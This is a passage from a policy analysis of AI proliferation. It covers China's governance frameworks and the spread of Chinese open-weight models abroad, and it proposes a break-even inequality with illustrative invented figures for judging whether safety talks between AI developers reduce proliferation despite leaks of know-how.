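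Guest and Williams were unsure how much priority China would give to keeping AI from third countries. There is some evidence that it cares about this. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, recommended that developers providing models abroad comply with export controls and improve their ability to trace how people use AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. China has since replaced that version, and its latest framework warns about models that evade safeguards but does not impose duties that depend on how capable a model is.

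China also has strong reasons to encourage the spread of its open models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how governments and companies in other countries build on Chinese weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's main national model is based on Alibaba's Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. China gains influence by giving these countries models they could not easily build themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese leadership's immediate priority was innovation and economic growth, despite its stated concern about safety.

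Chinese standards officials have begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, which could eventually limit the most dangerous releases. For now, open release also weakens the argument, which depends on leaked know-how staying in China. If a Chinese developer uses that know-how to improve an open-weight model, people in every other country can download the improvement. The trade works much better if the Chinese participants keep their most dangerous models closed, or if the dialogue leads them to do so.

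### A break-even test

The competing effects can be put into one inequality. Choose a particular outcome and period, for instance that a criminal group obtains a model capable of serious cyberattacks within two years. Then define four quantities:

- P is the chance of that outcome if the discussion does not take place.
- a is how much the discussion raises the chance that the relevant developers adopt a practice.
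- r is the share of the risk that the practice removes if they adopt it.
- L is how much leaks from the discussion add to the chance of the same outcome.

The discussion reduces proliferation if

a × r × P > L

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of proliferation is 40%, that discussion makes adoption ten percentage points more likely, and that adoption would remove a quarter of the risk. Discussion would then reduce the risk by 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.01, or one percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if leaks add less than that.

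The threshold is low because the three numbers on the left are all fractions, and multiplying them gives something much smaller than any of them. Other invented figures show how it moves:

| Situation | a | r | P | Leakage must add less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting example | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 percentage point |
| developers would probably have adopted the practice anyway | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.2 points |
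| someone is about to publish an equally dangerous model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.18 points |
| talks may persuade the last developer still publishing such models | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.2 points |

The White House study cannot be used to estimate *a*, because the 34-point gap between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum is a difference in average scores, and much of it may have existed before the members began meeting. No one has measured *r* either, though it should be larger for withholding weights than for running a test whose result a developer may ignore.

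The test also covers only one outcome at a time. If leaks mainly help a Chinese developer while the practice mainly stops criminals, the two effects have to be weighted by how harmful each outcome would be. For example, a dialogue might make it three percentage points more likely that the developer catches up early and one point less likely that criminals get a dangerous model. The dialogue would then be worth holding only if criminals getting the model would be more than three times as harmful as the developer catching up early.

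When leakage is very small, however, even a weak effect on adoption is enough for a discussion to reduce proliferation. Two companies discussing who at each company can delay a release might add only 0.05 percentage points to the risk. With r and P as in the starting example, their discussion would reduce proliferation if it raised the chance of adoption by more than half a percentage point.
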